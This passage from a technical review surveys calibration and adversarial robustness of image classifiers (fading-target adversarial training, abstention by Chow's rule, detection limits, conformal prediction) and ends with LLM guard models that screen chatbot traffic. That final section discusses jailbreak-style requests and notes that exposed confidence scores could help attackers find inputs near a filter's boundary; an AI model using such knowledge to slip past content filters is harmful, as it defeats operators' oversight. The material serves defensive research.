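4. Lower that group's target by a fixed multiple of the difference, and share the remainder equally among the other classes. If the network is underconfident, raise the target, but never above 1.

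Sorting the training images by confidence would be cheaper, but a network can overfit until it is nearly 100% confident about all of them.

Grouping the images lowered the ECE more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. When all images were in one group and shared one adjustable target, the ECE was 1.23% on CIFAR-10 and 2.65% on CIFAR-100. Using ten groups roughly halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 but lowered it only to 2.27% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 6.4%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary training and 10.1% for label smoothing. Accuracy hardly changed.

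The softened target is still crude, because an image that could be a cat or a dog gets the same extra probability for "truck" as for "dog". The distances are also measured to the model's own boundary, so a clear image gets a soft label if a badly placed boundary lies near it. Qin and colleagues tested calibration on unaltered, corrupted and unfamiliar images, and did not present the method as a defence against attacks.

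Newer work recommends the opposite adjustment to make robustness more even across classes. Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on some classes than on others. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reduced the difference by smoothing the labels of hard classes less (s = 0.05) and those of easy classes more (s = 0.35). A developer who wants predictions to be equally stable in every class therefore has a reason to train for more certainty on the classes where the network makes the most mistakes.

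### Confidence that fades with the perturbation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, let the target depend on how far an attack has moved the input. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack searches within ε for the perturbation δ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. The target for the perturbed image is

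λ · (original label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ.

At ‖δ‖ = ε, λ is 0 and the target is uniform. Stutz and colleagues set ρ = 10, which makes the target approach uniform quickly. With ten classes, the original label's target probability is 1 for the unaltered image, 0.41 at a tenth of the radius and 0.10 at half the radius. After training, the classifier rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold, chosen so that the classifier still accepts 99% of the unaltered images it labels correctly.

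A small example shows how this avoids the conflict with accuracy. Suppose two inputs are exactly ε apart, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1, and the first makes up 30% of the data. Adversarial training moves each input onto the other, so both points receive contradictory labels. The best it can do is give both points the more common label, which gives an error of 30%. Under the fading target, the moved copies have a uniform target, so the unaltered examples determine the predicted labels and the error is zero. The confidence is still wrong, because the average target for the correct class at the rarer input is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, although its class is certain.

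Stutz and colleagues compared the method with adversarial training that also used half unaltered and half attacked images. Both classifiers could reject inputs. The table gives the errors under attack among accepted inputs, for photographs of house numbers and for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, fading target | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading target |
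|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, ε = 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Same kind, ε = 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean size 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a few pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

Training a network to be unsure at ε helps most against types of attack that neither it nor the adversarially trained network was trained on. Adversarial training encourages high confidence up to ε but doesn't constrain confidence beyond it. A network trained to be unsure at ε tends to stay unsure further out. In tests, the network trained this way rejected every image that an attack had built from random noise, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network accepted 75% of them. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

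Despite its name, the method does not aim at calibration in the usual sense, because its targets depend on the size of the perturbation and not on η. A photograph of a horse with an imperceptible perturbation of size ε gets a target of 10% for "horse", although anyone can still see the horse. This may be why the method's ECE on CIFAR-100 was worse than that of ordinary training. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) adds that training adjusts the probability of the true class, while rejection uses the highest probability of any class. These probabilities differ exactly when the predicted label is wrong.

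Lowering the target as an image change becomes stronger makes more sense if the change removes information. Siedel et al. (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, describe a method that does this for ordinary image changes. The original version used only random cropping, and a heavily cropped photograph does show less of its subject. Siedel et al. report that the benefit shrinks when developers combine several kinds of image change.

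### Avoiding or relabelling changes of class

The contradictory labels in adversarial training come from perturbations that change the true class. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) try to leave out those perturbations in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*. "Calibrated" here describes the perturbations, and the experiments measure accuracy, not how closely confidence matches accuracy.

Their method first finds an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A second network then multiplies the change to each pixel by a factor between 0 and 1. This network is trained so that the classifier responds to the reduced change almost as it does to the full one, but still favours the original label. The classifier trains on images with the reduced changes, with extra weight on unaltered images that it gets wrong.

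On handwritten digits, the second network shrank the changes to the strokes but kept most of the changes to the background. This allowed training at ε = 0.4, where ordinary adversarial training failed to learn. On CIFAR-10, a higher weight on keeping the original label raised accuracy on unaltered images from 84.1% to 88.0%, but accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 54.9% to 49.9%.

The second goal is the method's weak point. Nobody knows the true label of a perturbed image, so Huang and colleagues substitute the classifier's own prediction. The method therefore keeps perturbations away from the model's boundary, which keeps them away from the optimal boundary only where the two boundaries agree.

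Dong and colleagues keep the perturbed images but change their labels. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially, then use its probabilities for each perturbed image as the targets for a second network. In principle this is close to what calibration near the boundary requires, because the target estimates the class probabilities at the perturbed input. They soften the teacher's probabilities with a temperature and mix them with the original label, choosing the temperature and the mixing weight by the log score on attacked validation images. For CIFAR-10, the temperature was 1.47 and the teacher's probabilities had a weight of 80%. The attacked validation images keep their original labels, so the tuning still depends on labels that some perturbations may have made wrong.

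*Soften to Defend* uses the network's own predictions to refine soft labels, and reports a lower expected calibration error on attacked images than ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues instead measured accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 47.4% during ordinary adversarial training and then fell to 41.4%. With the teacher's labels, it peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%.

### Training against underconfidence

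Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, argue that these methods neglect underconfidence. Their attack looks for a perturbation that makes the network as unsure as possible while its predicted label stays correct. In one case, a perturbation of 0.03 lowered a network's confidence in the correct label, Samoyed, from 40.1% to 2.3%.

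The attack minimises the cross-entropy to the true label plus w times the cross-entropy to a uniform prediction. This loss is lowest when the true class has probability (1 + w/K)/(1 + w), which is 0.25 for w = 5 and ten classes. The other classes get 0.083 each, so the predicted label is still correct. Inverse adversarial training then trains the network on these images with a target of 1 for the true class.

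That target could make a network overconfident near an ambiguous boundary. Suppose the network in the running example initially outputs η exactly. With w = 5 and two classes, the attack's target probability is 0.58, so it moves class 1 inputs towards 0.17 and class 0 inputs towards −0.17. With ε = 0.25, about 14% of class 1 inputs would land exactly on 0.17, including some that started on the wrong side of the boundary. Almost all the training inputs at that point would be class 1, so the network would learn to be nearly certain there, although the true probability is 0.58.

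The evidence for the method is limited. The paper is an unfinished draft with empty tables for its main comparison, and its signed calibration measure has opposite signs in the formula and the results. Its plots suggest that combining inverse with ordinary adversarial training resists ordinary attacks about as well as adversarial training alone, with less underconfidence under small inverse attacks. Stutz and colleagues' method was among the most sensitive to the inverse attack, as expected for a network trained to be unsure about perturbed images. The attack depends on access to the target network, since images made to cause underconfidence in one network had hardly any such effect on another.

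### Uncertainty about the attacker

The methods above train against a single worst-case perturbation per image. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) replaces this perturbation with a probability distribution over what an attacker might do, and derives two defences from it.

The first works during training. The probability of a label y for an image x becomes an average over possible attacked versions x′:

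p(y | x, θ) = ∫ p(y | x′, θ) · p(x′ | x, θ) dx′,

where θ stands for the network's weights and p(x′ | x, θ) describes the attacker. The defence also averages over many plausible settings of the weights, as a Bayesian network does. If the attacker always makes the same change and only one setting of the weights counts, the method reduces to adversarial training.

The second defence is applied when an input arrives. It assumes the input may have been altered and averages the predictions for the original inputs that could have produced it. This suits cases where the true label is that of the original input, such as a falsified blood reading. In the running example, suppose tampering adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of each class grows from 1 to 1.25, and the correct logit lead falls from 2x to 1.6x. A reading of 2 then justifies a confidence of 0.96 instead of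 0.98. These probabilities are calibrated for altered readings if the model of the attacker is right. Defending against a deliberate attacker would require a different model, and if that model were wrong, the confidence would be wrong too.

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on handwritten digits with Euclidean changes of up to 2:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 50-step attack | Log score, no attack | Log score, 50-step attack |
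|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Inferring the original image | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Training on a mixture of attacks greatly improved both accuracy and log score. Part of the advantage comes from a weak baseline, since the adversarial training it was compared with used only one-step attacks. The confidence estimates also remain poor. A classifier that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would have a log score of 2.30, which is better than every defence in the table achieves under attack. The version that infers the original image scores worse than 2.30 even on unaltered digits, probably because it replaces the distribution of possible originals with the training images themselves.

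### The methods compared

The figures in the next table come from different networks and tests, so they are comparable only within each row. The ECE figures are for CIFAR-100. None of these experiments checks confidence against human label distributions. Tao and colleagues used such distributions, but compared only methods that recalibrate an already trained network.

| Method | Target | Extra data or models | Accuracy, no attack | Calibration | Under attack |
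|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Original label at the worst point within ε | None | Lower than ordinary training | Usually underconfident | Labels much more stable |
| Label smoothing | Equally soft for every input | None | 79.2% to 78.9% | ECE 6.1% to 2.8% | Not a defence |
| Mixup | Blended labels at blended inputs | None | Usually higher | ECE 6.1% to 1.7% | Not a defence |
| Qin and colleagues | Softer for easily attacked inputs | Validation set, attacks on every image | Unchanged at 79.2% | ECE 6.1% to 2.3% | Not a defence |
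| Stutz and colleagues | Fades to uniform at ε | Held-out images to set the threshold | 91.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 | ECE 6.1% to 8.0% | Strong on unfamiliar attacks, with rejection |
| Huang and colleagues | Original label, at reduced perturbations | Second network | 83.0% to 84.1%, against adversarial training | Not the aim | Small gain, depending on the attack |
| Dong and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities at the worst point | Teacher network, validation set | 82.7% to 84.3%, against adversarial training | Used only to tune the targets | 47.4% to 49.1% accuracy |
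| Cheng and colleagues | Original label at the least confident correct point | None | No usable figures | Less underconfident under inverse attacks | Similar to adversarial training when combined with it |
| Arce and colleagues, mixture of attacks | Original label, averaged over random attacks | Model of the attacker | 96% to 97% on digits | Log score under attack 16.3 to 2.9 | 6% to 70% accuracy |

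### Results under stronger attacks

Several of the older gains shrink under stronger attacks. Under a 100-step attack on a small CIFAR-10 network, Huang and colleagues' method was 54.9% accurate and ordinary adversarial training was 51.9% accurate. Under the C&W attack, which directly targets the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, the figures were 50.8% and 50.9%. A version trained with the C&W attack kept a lead of 0.4 points on this network and 1.8 points on a larger one. Dong and colleagues tested with AutoAttack from the start, so their smaller gain of 1.7 points is better established.

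Stutz and colleagues' method is harder to judge. AutoAttack is designed only to change the label, which does no harm if the new label has low confidence and the classifier rejects the input. A fair attack has to find a wrong label with high confidence, but the fading target leaves the predictions almost flat near ε, so the attack has little gradient to follow. On house numbers, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6%. Taking the worst result for each image over seven attacks and 84 restarts raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the same procedure raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%. A less thorough test would therefore have greatly understated the fading target's error, and a stronger attack might raise it further.

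Better adversarial training has overtaken Stutz and colleagues' method against familiar attacks. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES had an error of 43.5% among accepted images, compared with 68.4% for their much smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which is larger than both, has a robust error of 26.3% at a slightly larger ε without rejecting any images.

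## Acting on uncertain predictions

Stutz and colleagues set their rejection threshold so that the classifier would still accept 99% of the images it labels correctly. This criterion ignores the consequences of a rejection. Rejecting a blood sample may mean a cheap repeat test, while rejecting a road sign may stop a car. The right threshold depends on how the harm from a rejection compares with the harm from a wrong label.

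### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the likeliest label is correct with probability p, giving that label costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c < 1 − p, which is the same as

p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. With two classes, it means abstaining when η(x) lies between c and 1 − c. The more likely class always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining never reduces the expected loss if c is 0.5 or more. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes and lets c vary with the input.

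In the running example with c = 0.3, the true probability of the likelier class reaches 0.7 at x = −0.42 and x = 0.42. A classifier whose reported probabilities equal η abstains between these points, on 20.5% of inputs. It mislabels 7.7% of all inputs, or 9.7% of those it labels. If it never abstained, it would mislabel 15.9%. Abstaining lowers the average loss from 0.159 to 0.077 + 0.3 × 0.205 = 0.139.

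The cost c must include everything that happens after the classifier abstains, including further mistakes. A doctor who sees only the same blood reading can do no better than the classifier, and at x = 0.1 would be wrong at least 45% of the time. Abstaining on an ambiguous input therefore helps only if the next step brings new information, such as a scan. But if the model is unsure because it has learned too little, a person may know the answer from the input alone.

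### What miscalibration costs

Chow's rule uses the true probability, but a real system has only the model's confidence. The classifiers in this table all have their boundary at 0 and would make the same errors if they labelled every input. They differ only in confidence, and each abstains when its confidence is below 0.7:

| Logit lead | Abstains on | Wrong labels | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
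| 2x (exact) | 20.5% | 7.7% | 0.139 |
| 200x (overconfident) | 0.2% | 15.8% | 0.158 |
| x (adversarial training, ε = 0.5) | 40.7% | 3.2% | 0.154 |
| 0.2x (very underconfident) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.300 |

The overconfident classifier gets almost no benefit from abstaining. The very underconfident one incurs almost twice the loss of a classifier that never abstains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same two failures in systems where a cheap model passes hard cases to an expensive one. An overconfident cheap model gets hard cases wrong without flagging them, and an underconfident one passes on easy cases it could have handled itself.

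Miscalibration raises the expected loss only if the confidence and the true probability p fall on opposite sides of 1 − c, and the increase is then |p − (1 − c)|. At c = 0.3, reporting 0.72 when the truth is 0.68 adds 0.02, and reporting 0.90 when the truth is 0.55 adds 0.15. Reporting 0.99 when the truth is 0.75 adds nothing, although it would raise the ECE. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. Chow's rule can therefore be optimal without exact probabilities, although *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that it requires them and that they are never known in practice.

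### What an attacker gains

Abstention makes it harder for an attacker to cause wrong labels, but it also lets them target the people who review the uncertain cases. Suppose the classifier reports η exactly, c is 0.3 and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.25. Without abstention, the attacker can cause a wrong label on 22.7% of inputs. Abstention lowers this to 12.0%, because a class 1 input then gets a wrong label only if it ends up below −0.42, so it must start below −0.17.

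The attacker can also push clear inputs into the uncertain zone if they lie within 0.67 of the boundary, which can raise the share sent for review from 20.5% to 32.5%. If the reviewers have time for only a quarter of the inputs, this attack does harm without causing any wrong labels. Pushing ambiguous inputs out of the zone cuts the share to 8.4%, so most of the inputs that needed review no longer get it.

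If the attacker picks whichever harm is greater for each input, the average loss is 0.196, compared with 0.227 for a classifier that can't abstain, so abstention still helps under attack in this example. The example is favourable, though, because η changes slowly. In real networks, small perturbations can change confidence much more.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Many researchers have hoped to avoid the difficulty of robust classification by only detecting adversarial examples and abstaining on them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this gains little. Call a detector robust at x for radius ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or abstains. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at x for radius ε/2:

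1. Given a possibly altered input x̂, run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector does label, and copy that label.

If an attacker moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. Conversely, given a classifier robust for ε/2, a detector that abstains whenever some input within ε/2 of x̂ gets a different label is robust for ε. Abstention therefore at most doubles the radius for which robustness is possible.

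Searching the whole ball is impractical for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't yield a usable classifier. It is mainly useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that radius. Such an improvement is possible in principle, but most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them. Certified results, which weak attacks can't inflate, fit the theorem closely, with robust accuracy of 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

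### Charging for abstention

Tramèr's definition does not count abstaining on a perturbed input as an error, however small the perturbation. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. On handwritten digits, Stutz and colleagues' method rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by that definition against changes of up to 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the images, some change of at most 0.02 made the classifier reject them. The fading training target helps explain this, because training used ε = 0.3 and the target for the original label had already fallen to about 0.55 at a change of 0.02.

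Chen and colleagues therefore make the penalty for rejection depend on the size r of the perturbation. In one version, the penalty is 1 when r is at most a small fraction of ε and 0 when r is larger. In another, it falls as (1 − r/ε)^t. The attacker then causes either a wrong label, which has a penalty of 1, or a rejection, whichever has the larger penalty.

Their defence rejects an input if an attack within a small radius changes its label, so it abstains in a narrow zone around the model's boundary, much as a GloRo Net does. Suppose every input is at least ¾ε from the boundary and the zone extends ¼ε on each side. A perturbation of up to ½ε cannot reach the zone, so the label stays correct. A perturbation of up to ε can cross the boundary but cannot leave the zone on the other side, so the classifier rejects the input instead of mislabelling it.

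The table gives the average cost on CIFAR-10 under the strongest combination of attacks, with ε = 8/255:

| Method | Rejecting perturbed inputs is free | Full cost up to 5% of ε | Cost falls as (1 − r/ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Stutz and colleagues | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
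| TRADES, rejection near the boundary | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

A cost of 1.000 means that the attacker succeeded on every test image. This result is harsher than necessary because 5% of 8/255 is less than half a brightness step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. But the method also did worst when rejection carried no penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their attacks being stronger than those in the original tests.

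Their cost function does not suit ambiguous inputs. It assigns the same cost to rejecting an unaltered input as to mislabelling it, so abstaining on a reading of 0.1 in the running example could never lower the cost. Under Chow's rule, the cost at r = 0 would be c. Their rejection zone, like a GloRo Net's, also does not depend on how ambiguous an input is.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

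Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee does not require the model to be calibrated. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each one the score 1 − (the model's probability for the correct label), so that a high score means a bad prediction.
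3. For 90% coverage, sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it Q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − Q.

With 99 examples, Q is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being at most Q, in which case the set contains the correct label.

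In the running example, conformal prediction with 90% coverage gives both labels to inputs within 0.28 of the boundary, which are 13.6% of the total. The model with a lead of 200x would produce the same sets, because they depend only on how the scores rank. Conformal prediction can therefore compensate for uniform overconfidence. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs. At x = 0.3, just outside the two-label zone, the set contains only class 1, which is correct 65% of the time, so a user who relies on the 90% figure there would be badly misled.

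An attack breaks the guarantee because attacked inputs have higher scores than the examples that determined Q. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.25 towards the other class, coverage in the running example drops from 90% to 84.9%. The developer can restore 90% coverage under attack by attacking the held-out examples in the same way before computing Q, but this raises the share of unaltered inputs that get both labels from 13.6% to 25.7%.

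Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this repair on image classifiers with a target of 90%. The table gives results for a vision transformer when the attacks on the held-out examples and on the test images both had a strength of 8/255:

| Attack strength in training | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 labels per set | CIFAR-100 coverage | CIFAR-100 labels per set |
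|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 7.97 | 91.1% | 70.5 |
| 4/255 | 90.7% | 4.38 | 90.0% | 17.1 |
| 8/255 | 91.4% | 2.71 | 89.7% | 4.9 |
| 12/255 | 90.0% | 1.11 | 91.4% | 3.1 |
| 16/255 | 90.3% | 1.46 | 90.8% | 3.5 |

Coverage was close to 90% throughout, but without adversarial training a typical set contained eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which gives a user almost no information. Adversarial training made the sets much smaller on these two datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it did not reliably shrink them. Sets averaged 160 labels without it and 178 with training at 8/255.

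The developer also has to guess how strong the attack will be. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, preparing for attacks of 8/255 gave a coverage of 93.0% against attacks of 2/255 and 85.2% against attacks of 14/255. Qian and Xing derive an approximation in which preparing for a stronger attack shifts the range of attack strengths with acceptable coverage but does not widen it.

The smallest sets probably make the network look more robust than it is. With attacks of 16/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 12/255 had a coverage of 89.9% with 1.03 labels per set. These figures imply that at least 77% of the sets contained only the correct label, so the network would be at least 77% accurate under attack at 16/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' extensively tested network is 73.7% accurate at half that radius. Qian and Xing used only single-step attacks, and the network may have learned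 to recognise them. Consistent with this, when the held-out examples were attacked at 8/255, the same network's coverage fell to 70.7% against much weaker test attacks of 2/255.

Some other repairs provably preserve coverage. If no perturbation within ε can change any label's probability by more than Lε, returning every label with probability at least 1 − Q − Lε preserves coverage against every such perturbation. The prediction sets grow with L, so this method has the same weakness as Lipschitz certificates for labels.

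### Content filters built from language models

Many companies that offer chatbots use a second language model, often called a guard model, to screen users' requests and the chatbot's responses. The guard reads a text and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Its confidence is the probability it gives to the chosen word, relative to the alternatives. The system blocks the text if the probability of "unsafe" exceeds a threshold.

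Label invariance is hard to define for such filters because there is no agreed definition of a small change to a text. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. One option is to require the same label for all paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models score paraphrases of the same text differently, and that training for consistent scores also improved calibration. This approach still requires judging which texts mean the same thing, which is least clear for borderline content.

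Chow's reasoning extends to errors with different losses. Suppose letting a harmful text through has a loss of 5, blocking a harmless one has a loss of 1 and human review has a loss of 0.3. Letting a text through has a lower expected loss than review if the probability of harm is below 0.3/5 = 0.06, and blocking has a lower expected loss than review if that probability is above 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Texts in between should go to a reviewer, so the filter's probabilities need to be accurate near both 0.06 and 0.7.

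The confidence scores of most current guard models are far from accurate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). The error also varied greatly between datasets, from 9.0% to 68.1% for the original Llama Guard. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

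On requests designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged.) An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same predictions, most of this miscalibration must be underconfidence. Sending low-confidence texts to reviewers would then give them many that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

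Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling was most useful for classifying responses, while contextual calibration worked well for requests. Contextual calibration uses an input with no content to estimate the model's bias toward one answer, then removes that bias, so it needs no labelled examples.

A different design reduces the error further. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to estimate how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe. The guard uses the difference between the two log probabilities as its logit for "unsafe". Its average ECE was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard. It also accepted 87.9% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard.

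This calculation assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only one text in 100 is unsafe, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.08, because multiplying the score's odds of 9 to 1 by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of 1 to 11. An operator has to adjust scores for how common unsafe texts are before applying any threshold based on how bad each kind of error is.

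*UniGuard* (2026) takes the costs into account during training by penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. It measures both against the average probability the guard assigns to the correct label when the same case appears in other formats. The penalty for underconfidence is smaller on the grounds that human review can handle underconfident predictions, which holds only while review is cheap and reviewers have time. In the running example at c = 0.3, the very underconfident classifier had the highest cost.

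### Why reasoning makes filters overconfident

Some guards write out their reasoning before they decide. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one with a guard that outputs only a probability. The simpler guard was slightly better at recognising harmful responses and about 150 times faster. Na designed its scoring to allow intermediate probabilities, which an operator needs to choose a threshold. Regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of the reasoning guard's verdicts on text, so rerunning it would rarely reveal that it was unsure.

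Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, investigated why models that reason first are so confident in their final label. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model in two ways. Supervised training taught the model to output the correct label directly. Reinforcement learning let it reason first and rewarded it whenever the final label was correct. These are the results for the largest model on two sets of content moderation data, of which only the first supplied training examples:

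| Training | OpenAI Moderation, accuracy | ECE | XSTest, accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 17.3% | 83.6% | 15.5% |
| Supervised | 88.1% | 3.9% | 86.8% | 6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.8% | 10.7% | 86.2% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, corrected | 88.5% | 7.1% | 88.7% | 6.4% |

Reinforcement learning cannot favour cautious answers if the model never produces any. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each moderation question from the untrained models, confidence in the final label was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.8% of answers. They suspected that the model chooses the label in its reasoning and then repeats it at the end. To test this, they swapped in reasoning from another example that led to the opposite label. The label flipped in at least 92% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. The confidence therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points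 to a label rather than how likely the label is to be correct.

The correction removes the final label from the usual reward calculation and applies a separate cross-entropy loss to it. If the label is correct, its target probability is 1. If it is wrong, "safe" and "unsafe" each get a target probability of 0.5.

These targets are still too high. Suppose the model is right on a fraction p of similar texts. With two options, the average target for its chosen label is p + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.8 when p is 0.6. The remaining overconfidence, averaged over a dataset, would be half the error rate. For the corrected model on OpenAI Moderation, that is 5.8%, a little below the measured 7.1%. Using the recorded label as the target would remove this bias, but the final label could then contradict the reasoning, which Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

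An alternative is to recalibrate after training. Isotonic regression cut the ECE on OpenAI Moderation from 10.7% to 4.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning and from 7.1% to 3.8% for the corrected version, which removed most of the difference between them. To choose which texts to review, however, an operator also needs confidence values that differ between texts. If a filter gives every text the same confidence, recalibration can make that number accurate, but Chow's rule would still send either every text to a reviewer or none. The correction during training spreads the confidence values out, which gives the operator some basis for choosing.

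Yaldiz and colleagues warn that accurate confidence scores could also help an attacker find texts near a filter's decision boundary. They recommend keeping the scores internal and using them only to route cases and enforce policies, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.
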